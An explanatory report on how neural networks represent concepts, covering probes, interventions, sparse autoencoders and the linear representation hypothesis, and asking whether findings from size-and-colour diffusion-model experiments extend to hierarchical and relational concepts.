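# Hierarchical and relational concepts in neural networks, and what tests on simple attributes miss

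## How neural networks represent concepts and how researchers read them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. Programmers don't specify what counts as red, as a bird, or as being to the left of something else, yet trained networks respond to such properties. Interpretability is the field that studies how they do this. In this field, a concept is any property or category that a person can name and check for in an input.

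Concepts differ in structure. Colour and size are attributes of a single object, and an experimenter can vary them separately, so a red circle can be large or small. Categories are nested, since every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal. "Left of" is a relation between two objects, and their order matters. Many controlled experiments on how networks learn concepts use attributes like colour and size, which are easy to generate and score. This report examines whether the findings and methods from those experiments extend to nested and relational concepts, which first requires explaining a few tools.

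### Representations and concept directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is a representation of that input. It is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Real networks use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

A layer might represent a small red circle as (0.6, 0.8, 2), a medium one as (1.2, 1.6, 2) and a large one as (1.8, 2.4, 2). The first two entries both change with size, so neither alone is "the size number". The inner product of each representation with the vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. It is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the small circle, 2 for the medium one and 3 for the large one. The vector v is a concept direction for size because this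 inner product rises and falls with size. If the third entry tracks how red the circle is, a change of colour does not affect the size reading, because the third entry of v is 0.

The word "representation" also covers the learned weights that stand for a word in a language model, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

### Language models, vision transformers and diffusion models

Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each token starts as a vector from a learned table, and every layer adds to that vector, partly through attention. Attention scores each position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the information at those positions. In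 "the cup is left of the plate", information about the cup can reach the position of "plate" only through attention.

After the last layer the model has one vector for the whole context, λ(x), and compares it with an unembedding vector γ(y), of which there is one for every token y that the model can output. The score of a token is the inner product of the two vectors, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

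P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) use the context "He is the" as an example in slides for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. If "king", "man" and "PhD" were the only possible next words and scored 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Unembedding vectors do not depend on the context, so they are a convenient place to look for geometry among word meanings.

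A vision transformer applies the same design to images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and treated the patches like words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches. Every patch can attend to every other patch. The network processes an extra vector, the class token, along with the patches and computes its answer from that token's final state. The model also adds a learned position vector to each patch, but at the start of training these vectors contain no information about the patches' two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn every spatial relation between patches from examples, which matters for concepts like "left of".

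Diffusion models generate images and are trained by adding random noise of a known strength to real images and adjusting the network to predict that noise. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text-conditioned model also takes an input, called the conditioning, that steers this process towards an image that fits a description. The conditioning usually consists of vectors that a separate text model computes from the prompt, and attention links parts of the image to the words. In small experiments, it can be just a list of attribute values. Either way, the experimenter can request a combination of concepts and check whether the image contains it.

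### Probes and interventions

Researchers often test whether a representation contains a concept by training a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's internal vectors. They run the network on labelled inputs, save the vectors from one layer, fit the probe to some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. Training the probe doesn't change the network. A linear probe computes the inner product w·x of a learned vector w and a saved vector x, adds a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. The vector w is in effect a concept direction.

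A probe's result depends heavily on which concept researchers train it to detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy in the fourth layer rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by their colour.

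A high score shows that the concept can be recovered from the vector, but not that the rest of the network recovers it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, named this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it can arise when a vector still holds information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

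The probe's training data can also be misleading. Suppose every large circle in the circle example were deep red and every small one pale. The third entry would then predict size perfectly, and a probe might rely on it, even though raising that entry would make a circle redder, not larger. When attributes are independent, an experimenter can easily avoid this problem by sampling size and colour separately.

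To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers perform an intervention. They deliberately change a representation, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the output with their prediction. The simplest intervention adds a multiple α of a concept direction v to the representation. In a language model, adding αv to the context vector changes the score of each word y by α(v·γ(y)), so a direction for female versus male should raise the score of "queen" relative to "king". Park and colleagues also require the intervention to change only the target concept, so a gender direction that also turned English into French would fail.

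Another kind of intervention, activation patching, copies part of a representation from one run of the network into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it alongside probes on a vision transformer that they had trained to count black squares and rectangles, and the two methods gave different results. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the representation of an image patch containing an object, yet swapping these representations between images left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the same patches, but copying the representation of one object's patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images already contained that object.

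The experiment covers one trained network and 20 pairs of images, but a single clear case is enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. Probes could read the count from the class token by the middle layers, while patching that token had an effect only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token in between. If so, a patch at one layer may have no effect only because later layers overwrote it.

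Even when researchers can read a concept from a network and the network uses it, the direction that best predicts a behaviour may not be the one that best steers it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point to several reports of such systems in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and added directions are sensible tools if the linear representation hypothesis holds. Under this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, and a representation is a weighted sum of a few of them, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where each v is a direction of length one and each weight a is the strength of a concept in the input. The representation of the large red circle above is such a sum, with weight 3 on size and weight 2 on redness. Researchers usually assume that most weights are zero for any one input and that the directions are nearly at right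 angles, so the inner product of x with v₁ is close to a₁. Because the angles don't have to be exactly right angles, a network can represent more concepts than the vector has entries, which is called superposition, but the readings then contain small errors. For example, if v₁ and v₂ have an inner product of 0.1 and a₂ is 2, the reading for a₁ is off by 0.2. The hypothesis has known exceptions.

The appeal of the hypothesis that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". From the start, how regular such patterns looked depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in some tests and under 30% in a larger one. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts are directions, from a weak version, on which some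 are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and whether it is about information being present or being used. That seems the right standard, and it rules out treating success with one kind of concept as evidence about another.

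The days of the week and the months are the best-known exceptions to the idea that a single direction represents each concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days in order around a circle, which requires two dimensions, and do the same with the months. Interventions on two models indicated that they use these circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

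In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a model's representation around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states rather than a continuous variable. Moving along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, so a point between Wednesday and Thursday did not represent late Wednesday. The weekday representations do form a circle, but no one has found a meaning for much of the curve drawn through them.

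### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept that its builders thought to label. Sparse autoencoders start from the other end. They take the idea of a sum of a few directions for granted and try to discover the directions from unlabelled activations. The encoder half multiplies a representation x by a matrix E and sets negative results to zero, which gives a list of activations f. The decoder half multiplies each activation by its own vector from a learned dictionary D and adds up the products. Training minimises

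‖x − Df‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count so that training by small adjustments works. The dictionary normally has many more entries than x has dimensions. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation, is called a latent.

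Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a latent and try to name it. One latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge. But the training objective rewards only reconstructing the model's activations accurately from a few latents, so whether those latents match concepts a person would name has to be tested.

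Latents can also help check what a probe has found. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split its direction into the contributions of 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents by how strongly the probe relied on them, and again by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for latents that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower on statements that were not used for the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%. This is a small study of one model, and the size of the effect may not hold up, but it supports the same conclusion as the counting experiment, that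 a probe's direction can mix what the network uses with what it does not.

### Concepts that do not vary independently

All of these methods suit size and colour, because an experimenter can balance the data for a probe, change one attribute by intervention, and check that the other did not change. Nested concepts do not allow this. No input is a robin without being a bird, so no dataset can contain all four combinations of the two. A probe for "bird" tested against chairs and lorries may be detecting "animal". If someone subtracts the direction for "animal" from the representation of a robin, the correct output is unclear. The theory has a similar gap. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) note in the abstract of their paper on hierarchical concepts that earlier research made the linear hypothesis precise for concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female, but many concepts have none.

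Relations cause a different problem. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a scene with a duck perched on a capybara. If the network represents this scene as the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector, a capybara perched on a duck has the same representation. Probes for "duck" and "capybara" would both score perfectly, even though the representation doesn't record which animal is on top.

A 2024 experimental study of size and colour lists the simplicity of its setup as a limitation. Tools and experiments developed on concepts that vary independently may not work for concepts that are nested or that hold between objects.

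## Attributes, hierarchies and relations defined

Attributes, hierarchies and relations differ in which combinations of labels can occur and in how many objects determine whether a label is true.

### Independent attributes

An attribute is a property of one object that takes one of several values. Philosophers call an attribute such as colour a determinable and a value such as red a determinate, terms that the logician W. E. Johnson revived in 1921, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Determinables and Determinates*. To describe an object, an experimenter writes down one value for each attribute, which gives a list z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_d). The attributes are independent when the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of its entries:

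P(z) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_d).

If objects come in two sizes, two colours and two shapes, and all eight combinations are equally likely, then knowing that an object is red gives no information about its size.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula in its framework. It defines a concept space as the set of all possible lists z and pairs it with a generator, a program that turns each list into an image. Because the entries vary separately, an experimenter can change the colour entry and run the generator again to get the same object in a different colour. The paper studies size and colour, and this simple setup raised the question of hierarchies and relations.

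The formula is about probabilities, whereas changing one attribute alone is about what is possible, so attributes that break the formula can still be changed separately. Shape and colour are correlated in ordinary photographs, where most strawberries are red, but a request for a yellow strawberry is still clear. The study's training images also break the formula. For their main experiments, the researchers generated 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and kept small blue circles for testing. A third of the training images are blue and a third are small, so independence would make a ninth of them small and blue, but none are. The generator could still produce the missing images, so the combination can be used as a test. An experimenter can remove such a correlation by collecting or generating different examples.

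### Hierarchies of kinds

In a hierarchy of kinds, one concept is the child of another when everything that falls under the child also falls under the parent, but not the other way round. "Robin" is a child of "bird", for example, and no new example will be a robin but not a bird.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a concept hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from broader concepts (parents) to narrower ones (children) and never form a loop. They omit arrows that are implied by others, so "animal" points to "bird" and "bird" to "robin", but "animal" does not point directly to "robin". A concept may have several parents. For example, "mother" falls under both "woman" and "parent".

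Suppose a dataset contains a robin, a salmon, an oak and a daisy, all equally likely, and someone labels each with five yes/no answers.

| | Animal | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Daisy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five yes/no labels have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, but only four occur here. Half of the organisms are animals and a quarter are birds, so if the labels were independent, the probability of "animal and bird" would be 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because every bird is an animal. The probability of "bird and fish" would be 1/16 if the labels were independent, but it is actually zero.

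Two further combinations describe things outside the example. A dog is an animal but neither a bird nor a fish, and moss fits none of the five labels. The other 26 combinations are contradictory, such as a fish that is also a tree or a bird that is not an animal. A program that drew the five labels separately, with the right frequency for each, would produce one of these 26 about 47% of the time.

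The same problem affects attempts to change one label alone. An image generator can follow the instruction "Make the small circle blue and keep it small", but nothing can satisfy "Change the robin from animal to plant and keep it a bird", because every bird is an animal. Going from robin to oak changes three labels, and changing them one at a time always produces a contradiction or something outside the dataset along the way.

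### Attributes that exist on only one branch

An object's category also determines which attributes it has. Beak shape applies to a robin but not to an oak, so it would be wrong to record the oak's beak shape as zero or unknown. A list with a fixed number of entries handles this badly, since each entry must contain something for every object.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, tried to model data with this structure. Disentanglement means training a network so that each entry of its representation tracks one of the factors that produced the data, such as position or colour. Common methods assume that these factors are independent and always present. Ross and Doshi-Velez compare their alternative to a control panel with sliders for continuous factors and buttons for categories, where pressing a button brings up more sliders.

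Their dataset Spaceshapes contains small black-and-white images of a moon, a star or a ship. Every image has a horizontal position x and a vertical position y. Only moons have a phase, only stars have a sharpness of shine, and only ships have an angle. A ship may also have a jet, and only then does the jet have a length. A moon therefore takes three continuous numbers to describe and a ship with a jet takes four. The probability of a particular ship with a jet is

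P(x) × P(y) × P(ship) × P(angle | ship) × P(jet | ship) × P(length | jet),

where the bar means "given". The formula is still a product, but several of its factors make sense only after an earlier choice, so the independence holds within a branch.

To learn this structure without labels, Ross and Doshi-Velez compress the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of numbers. Around each compressed image, their algorithm estimates the directions in which neighbouring images vary, and it groups neighbours that vary in the same directions. It then arranges the groups into a tree based on which higher-dimensional groups surround which lower-dimensional ones. A second autoencoder uses the tree to switch off the entries in its list that do not apply to an image. Its training penalises dependence between the remaining entries. The algorithm estimates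 this dependence by shuffling each entry's values among only the images in which that entry is active.

On eight of nine artificial datasets, the algorithm recovered the correct tree. On the ninth, which had the most complex branching, it usually missed two or three of the eight deepest groups. The full method also scored higher than all six methods without a learned hierarchy. For one dataset, Ross and Doshi-Velez gave the second autoencoder the correct tree and each example's branch. Adding a penalty for any dependence between entries did not help, but penalising dependence only within branches brought the score close to the best possible. Complete independence between entries is therefore the wrong training goal for this kind of data.

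Their results come from clean, artificial data, and their trees allow each group only one parent. They also found that the data do not determine where in the tree an attribute belongs. Phase, shine and angle could be combined into a single slider at the top of the tree whose effect depends on the shape, and a person using the control panel would hardly notice the difference.

The same method works on the four organisms. We can replace the five labels with two, one for "animal or plant" and another for "bird or tree, as opposed to fish or flower". These two labels are independent, and each of their four combinations has probability 1/4 and describes exactly one organism. The probabilities no longer show the hierarchy, but the second label corresponds to no concept people use. Whether labels are independent therefore depends on how they are chosen as well as on the objects.

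Ross and Doshi-Velez also give a reason why a network might learn a branching representation on its own. Suppose seven eighths of the items in a dataset need one number each and the rest need eight. Storing eight 32-bit numbers for every item takes 256 bits per item. Storing only the numbers that apply, plus one bit to record the item's type, takes an average of 61 bits. They suggest that training that rewards compression might therefore favour branches, but they did not test this.

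### Relations between objects

Attributes and kinds describe one object at a time. A relational concept is true or false of two or more objects together, usually in a fixed order. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) contrast asking whether X is large, which involves one object, with asking whether X is heavier than Y, which involves two. Logicians call the first kind of concept a unary predicate and the second a binary predicate.

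Each place in a relation is a role, and the object that occupies it is the filler. In "the cup is left of the plate", the cup fills the role of the thing on the left. Swapping the fillers makes a true statement false, because "left of" is asymmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an asymmetric relation as one that never holds in both directions between the same two things. "Same size as" is symmetric because if it holds in one direction, it also holds in the other, so the order of the fillers makes no difference.

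Suppose five objects stand in a row on a shelf. A yes/no attribute such as "is red" needs five answers, one per object, and all 2⁵ = 32 sets of answers are possible. "Left of" needs an answer for every ordered pair of different objects. There are 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of answers, but almost none of them describe a row of objects. Of any two objects, exactly one is on the left, which reduces the number to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The answers also can't form a cycle, with the cup left of the plate, the plate left of the jug and the jug left of the cup. That leaves 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sets, one for each way of lining up the objects.

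None of the 20 answers can change alone. Swapping two neighbours changes two of them, and moving the leftmost object to the right-hand end changes eight. The constraints here are between different pairs of objects, whereas in the hierarchy they were between the labels of a single object.

An experimenter could draw a horizontal position for each object instead of drawing the 20 answers. The five positions can be independent attributes, and comparing them yields every fact about left and right. So a scene made entirely from independent attributes can still contain relations. But the comparison works only if the description records which position belongs to which object. The list "cup, plate, left position, right position" could describe either a cup to the left of a plate or a plate to the left of a cup.

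Researchers call the task of keeping these things together binding. This was also the difficulty with the duck on the capybara, and it arises even without a relation. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of features for two colours and two fruits, which fit a red apple and a green pear as well as a green apple and a red pear. Several schemes for combining vectors would remove the ambiguity. It cannot occur in the size-and-colour experiments, because each picture contains only one object. The generator of Park, Okawa and colleagues includes a horizontal and a vertical position, but only one of each, so there is no second position to compare.

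Positions determine "left of", but some relations depend on the surroundings as well as the attributes of the objects involved. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of a stone, which falls with greater acceleration than a feather in air but not in a vacuum.

### Other things called hierarchies

Ross and Doshi-Velez say that some notions of hierarchy in research on representations have little in common. At least four such notions matter for experiments on concepts, and confusing them makes results look more general than they are.

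Concepts can form a hierarchy of kinds, such as robin and bird, or a hierarchy of parts, such as wheel and car. A robin is a bird and inherits the properties of birds, but a wheel is not a car and doesn't inherit the properties of cars in the same way. In a hierarchy of kinds, the lower concept implies the higher one, so a photograph that shows a robin shows a bird. In a hierarchy of parts, the implication tends to run the other way, since a photograph of a whole car nearly always shows wheels, but a photograph of a wheel may show a bicycle.

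Grandien and colleagues count both as common types of concept hierarchy, and their own definition is broader than inclusion between kinds. They treat "tennis" as a parent of "tennis racket" because the racket is a specific aspect of tennis, even though it is not a kind of tennis. Their definition concerns what is present in an input, such as an image, rather than what an object is. This suits sparse autoencoders, whose latents respond to inputs. It also means that a latent for tennis could seem to be the parent of a latent for rackets only because tennis and rackets tend to appear in the same pictures.

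A grammar produces another kind of nesting. One rule expands a sentence into phrases and further rules expand the phrases into words, forming a tree of parts whose shape depends on the rules. The random hierarchy model, which generates artificial training data, works this way. A network that masters such data has learned how units combine, which is different from learning that robins are birds.

People also use "hierarchy" to describe the order in which a network learns combinations of attributes during training. It might first learn combinations that differ from its training examples in one attribute, and only later those that differ in two. This order can appear even if the concepts are independent.

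### "Is a kind of" and relations between objects

"A robin is a kind of bird" relates two concepts, while "the cup is left of the plate" relates two objects. The sentences look alike because both connect two nouns.

Description logics, a family of formal languages for recording knowledge, distinguish attributes, hierarchies and relations. *Defeasible Inclusions in Low-Complexity DLs* (2014) lists a separate form of statement for each. A concept inclusion, such as Robin ⊑ Bird, places one concept under another. A concept assertion, such as Bird(a), places an individual a under a concept. A role assertion, such as LeftOf(a, b), connects two individuals. "Role" here means the whole relation, not one of its argument positions.

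Moving the cup to the other side of the plate makes LeftOf(cup, plate) false, but changing a particular robin doesn't affect Robin ⊑ Bird. A network could learn once that robins are birds and apply this to every input, but it has to work out from each picture whether the cup is left of the plate. Some relations between individuals are stable enough for a language model to store, such as Paris being the capital of France.

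Relations can form a hierarchy, so a concept can be both hierarchical and relational. Description logics, for example, allow "mother of" to be placed under "parent of", which means that whenever the narrower relation holds between two people, the broader one does too.

### Hard cases

Colour is the standard example of an attribute, but colours also form hierarchies. Every scarlet thing is red and some red things are not scarlet, so red and scarlet meet the definition of parent and child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* treats red as specific in relation to colour and general in relation to scarlet. It also notes an apparent difference between colours and species. A definition of a species can add a distinguishing feature to the broader category, as in the traditional definition of a human as a rational animal, but no separate feature seems to turn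 red into scarlet. A network might represent the two sorts of hierarchy differently, so results for animals need not apply to shades.

Whether something is "large" depends on a standard of comparison, even though the word grammatically takes one object and Battaglia and colleagues list "is X large?" among questions about a single entity. For animals, the standard is usually the size of others of the same kind, so a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant. Judging whether an elephant is large therefore requires its size, its kind and some knowledge of how big elephants usually are. A concept direction that tracks height in centimetres would wrongly rank even a large mouse as less large than every elephant.

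"Mother" is a noun like "robin", and it has a place in a hierarchy, since all mothers are parents. But a woman is a mother because of her relation to a child, not because of any property she has by herself. *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* (2017) shows how a logic can build such concepts, with an expression for individuals who have a child and whose gender is male. By requiring that someone fills the child's role, the expression turns the relation "has a child" into a concept that applies to one person at a time. "Neighbour", "guest" and "employee" have the same structure. A probe trained on the word "mother" could score well by detecting women of a certain age, without any information about who is whose mother.

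Whether a word names a simple attribute, a hierarchical concept or a relational one depends partly on the experimenter's choices. In the experiments of Park, Okawa and colleagues, "red" is a range of shades, for example those with a red value between 0.7 and 0.9 and green and blue values between 0.1 and 0.3. Naming part of that range "scarlet" would create a hierarchy without changing any images. "Large" and "small" are also two ranges on one scale, and the same standard applies to every circle, so "large" doesn't change meaning as it does between elephants and mice. The researchers put one object in each picture and varied its size and colour separately, which made the two attributes independent by construction. The same words would name hierarchical or relational concepts if the labels were finer, the standard of comparison varied or the scene contained a second object.

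## What the size-and-colour experiments found

The 2024 study of size and colour built on a 2023 paper by several of the same researchers, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues). Image generators of the time could produce some combinations that were probably not in their training data, but failed unpredictably at others. For example, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a recoloured panda it changed the background or the lighting instead. The training set was too large for anyone to check which combinations it contained, so the researchers built a small artificial world in which they controlled every image. They compare this to studying mice or fruit flies before humans, and warn that their results may not transfer directly to large models.

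### Learning in order of distance

Each image in this dataset is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one object on a blank background. The object is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight classes. Okawa and colleagues draw the classes as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in only one attribute. The concept distance between two classes is the number of attributes in which they differ.

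The researchers trained a diffusion model on 5,000 images from four classes: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. They conditioned the model on a list of three digits, such as 000 for a large red circle. Small blue triangles differ from the nearest training class in two attributes, and the other three held-out classes differ in one.

During each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researchers generated 50 images per class and used probes to classify their shape, colour and size. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch, but the objects were mostly red, the colour of three of the four training classes. The model began to produce blue objects for held-out classes at distance one around the 20th epoch. It began to produce small blue triangles, at distance two, around the 40th. With background colour as a fourth attribute, the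 model again learned nearer combinations before more distant ones.

Rarity in the training data could also explain this order. Triangles, blue objects and small objects each appeared in only one of the four training classes. A small blue triangle combines three of these rarer values, while the other held-out classes combine two. Distance and rarity therefore increase together, and the order alone cannot separate their effects.

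### Why success on a combination looks sudden

An image of a small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct. If the model gets each attribute right half the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of images. When accuracy on each attribute rises to 65%, 80% and then 95%, accuracy on the combination rises to 27%, 51% and 86%, so equal improvements in the attributes produce increasingly large improvements in the combination. Okawa and colleagues call this multiplicative emergence and suggest that it partly explains why abilities appear suddenly in large models.

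They illustrate the idea with a formula. Suppose a model needs n separate abilities and has a probability p of acquiring each one in any time step. If it acquires them independently and never loses them, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, a single ability takes 22 steps to reach a probability of 90%, two take 29, four take 35 and eight take 42. Each doubling adds only six or seven steps, so a model that keeps training could acquire many combinations within a short period.

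How sudden the change looks depends partly on the score. The average of the three accuracies rose more smoothly than the joint score, but it gives partial credit for a small red triangle, which would not satisfy a user who asked for a small blue one. Colour accuracy also stayed well below shape and size accuracy until late in training, so much of the jump for small blue triangles came from the model learning to change the colour, rather than from three equal improvements multiplying together.

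The share of images with all three attributes right also depends on whether the errors are independent. If each attribute is right in 80% of images, all three are right in 80% when the errors always fall on the same images, but in only 40% when they never overlap.

### When the training examples are misleading

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples of a class from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours, but it needed more large red triangles than that to learn to change shapes. They suggest that developers may not have to remove every example of a harmful concept to keep it out of a model. But the thresholds differed even between colour and shape, so developers cannot take a usable number from these experiments.

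In another experiment, all the small objects in the training data were blue triangles. When the researchers asked for small red or blue circles, the model drew small triangles. The training data included both large red circles and large red triangles, but the model still treated small size and triangular shape as one property. Further training on a missing class did not fix the error. When the added class was a small circle, the model also lost concepts it had already learned.

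The researchers then flipped the training sets along the axes of the cube, for example by swapping the two sizes. Two of the four flipped sets produced the same failure. One of these was a flipped version of the original design, even though the original had worked, while one flipped version of the misleading design did not produce the failure. The outcome therefore depended on which shapes, colours and sizes occupied the corners of the cube, as well as on how the training classes were arranged on it.

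### Concept signal

Why did colour take longer than shape and size? In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park and colleagues propose that the order depends on how strongly each concept affects the image. With G for the generator of their concept space and zᵢ for the value of one concept, they define the concept signal as

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

which is the amount by which the image changes for a small change in that concept. Training a diffusion model penalises squared errors in its predictions, so a concept with a large effect on the pixels gives it more to gain.

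The researchers could adjust this signal. For a strong colour signal, they set the average red to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the average blue to (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), where the numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue light. The squared difference is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 for every pixel of the object. For a weak signal, they used (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), for which the squared difference is 0.08, one sixteenth as much. To change the size signal, they moved the average large and small sizes closer together or further apart.

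The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the model had to generate small blue circles after training on the other three combinations of size and colour. Park and colleagues measured learning speed as one divided by the number of gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights) needed to reach 80% accuracy on this held-out class. For both colour and size, a stronger signal made learning faster.

Park and colleagues also plotted the model's progress as a path, with colour accuracy on one axis and size accuracy on the other. When the model was asked for small blue circles, which were not among its training classes, its images first resembled small red circles if size had the stronger signal, or large blue ones if colour did. They call this stage concept memorization, because the model responds to an unfamiliar request with something close to a training class. Later the path turned sharply towards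 small blue circles. If training had stopped before the turn, the model would have seemed able only to repeat the classes it had seen.

### Hidden capabilities

The sharp turn suggested that the model had learned to vary size and colour separately before it answered ordinary requests correctly. To test this, Park and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training and tried two other ways of getting those copies to produce small blue circles.

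One was an intervention on the vector h that the network computes from the conditioning. They calculated the part of h that lies along a direction for "blue" and the part along a direction for "large", then added more of the former and removed some of the latter:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large.

They tried four values each for α and β. The other method, which they call overprompting, exaggerates the request itself. If blue circles in training had an average colour of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers might ask for (0.15, 0.15, 0.85). They tried five strengths of blue and reported the best result.

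Both methods produced small blue circles after about 6,000 gradient steps in all five training runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and others never succeeded. Park and colleagues compare this to cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance. For example, a bilingual person who usually speaks one language is still competent in the other. The researchers hypothesise that generative models in general acquire such hidden capabilities suddenly, and that ordinary prompts may not reveal them.

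The comparison favours the alternative methods, since the researchers could choose the best of several strengths for them but used a single ordinary prompt. This advantage cannot explain the timing, because none of the strengths worked before about 6,000 steps, and when the change happened hardly varied between runs. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies the effect of the conditioning on the generated image, also became useful only after the change.

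What happens between the turn and success with ordinary prompts is less clear. Park and colleagues suggest that the network is learning to connect the prompt to concepts it can already manipulate. To test this, they took the fully trained version of the component that processes the conditioning and put it into earlier copies of the model. In some runs, this made ordinary prompts work at about the time the interventions began to work, but in others it did not. The division of labour the explanation requires may therefore arise only in some networks. The study reports no tests of statistical significance.

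### Prompts that leave out a concept

People rarely caption a photograph of a strawberry "red strawberry", because they take the colour for granted. Park and colleagues imitated this by deleting the colour from some training prompts for red triangles. They also trained the model on red circles and blue circles, then tested it on blue triangles with complete prompts.

When every training prompt stated the colour, the model produced blue triangles when asked for them. As the share of prompts that omitted the colour increased, learning slowed and the triangles turned from blue to purple and then to red. With the colour missing from every red-triangle prompt, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones, because it had learned red as part of its concept of a triangle.

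Part of the problem was again that ordinary prompts did not elicit the ability. With half of the prompts incomplete, three of five runs still failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. Because the test masked only half of the prompts, it does not establish that the capability exists when all of them are masked.

### Checks on photographs of faces

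Both studies repeated parts of their experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". Okawa and colleagues used 15,000 images and three attributes: gender, smiling and hair colour. The model again mostly learned combinations in order of distance, although not every class reached full accuracy. One held-out class improved before the training classes did, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the data.

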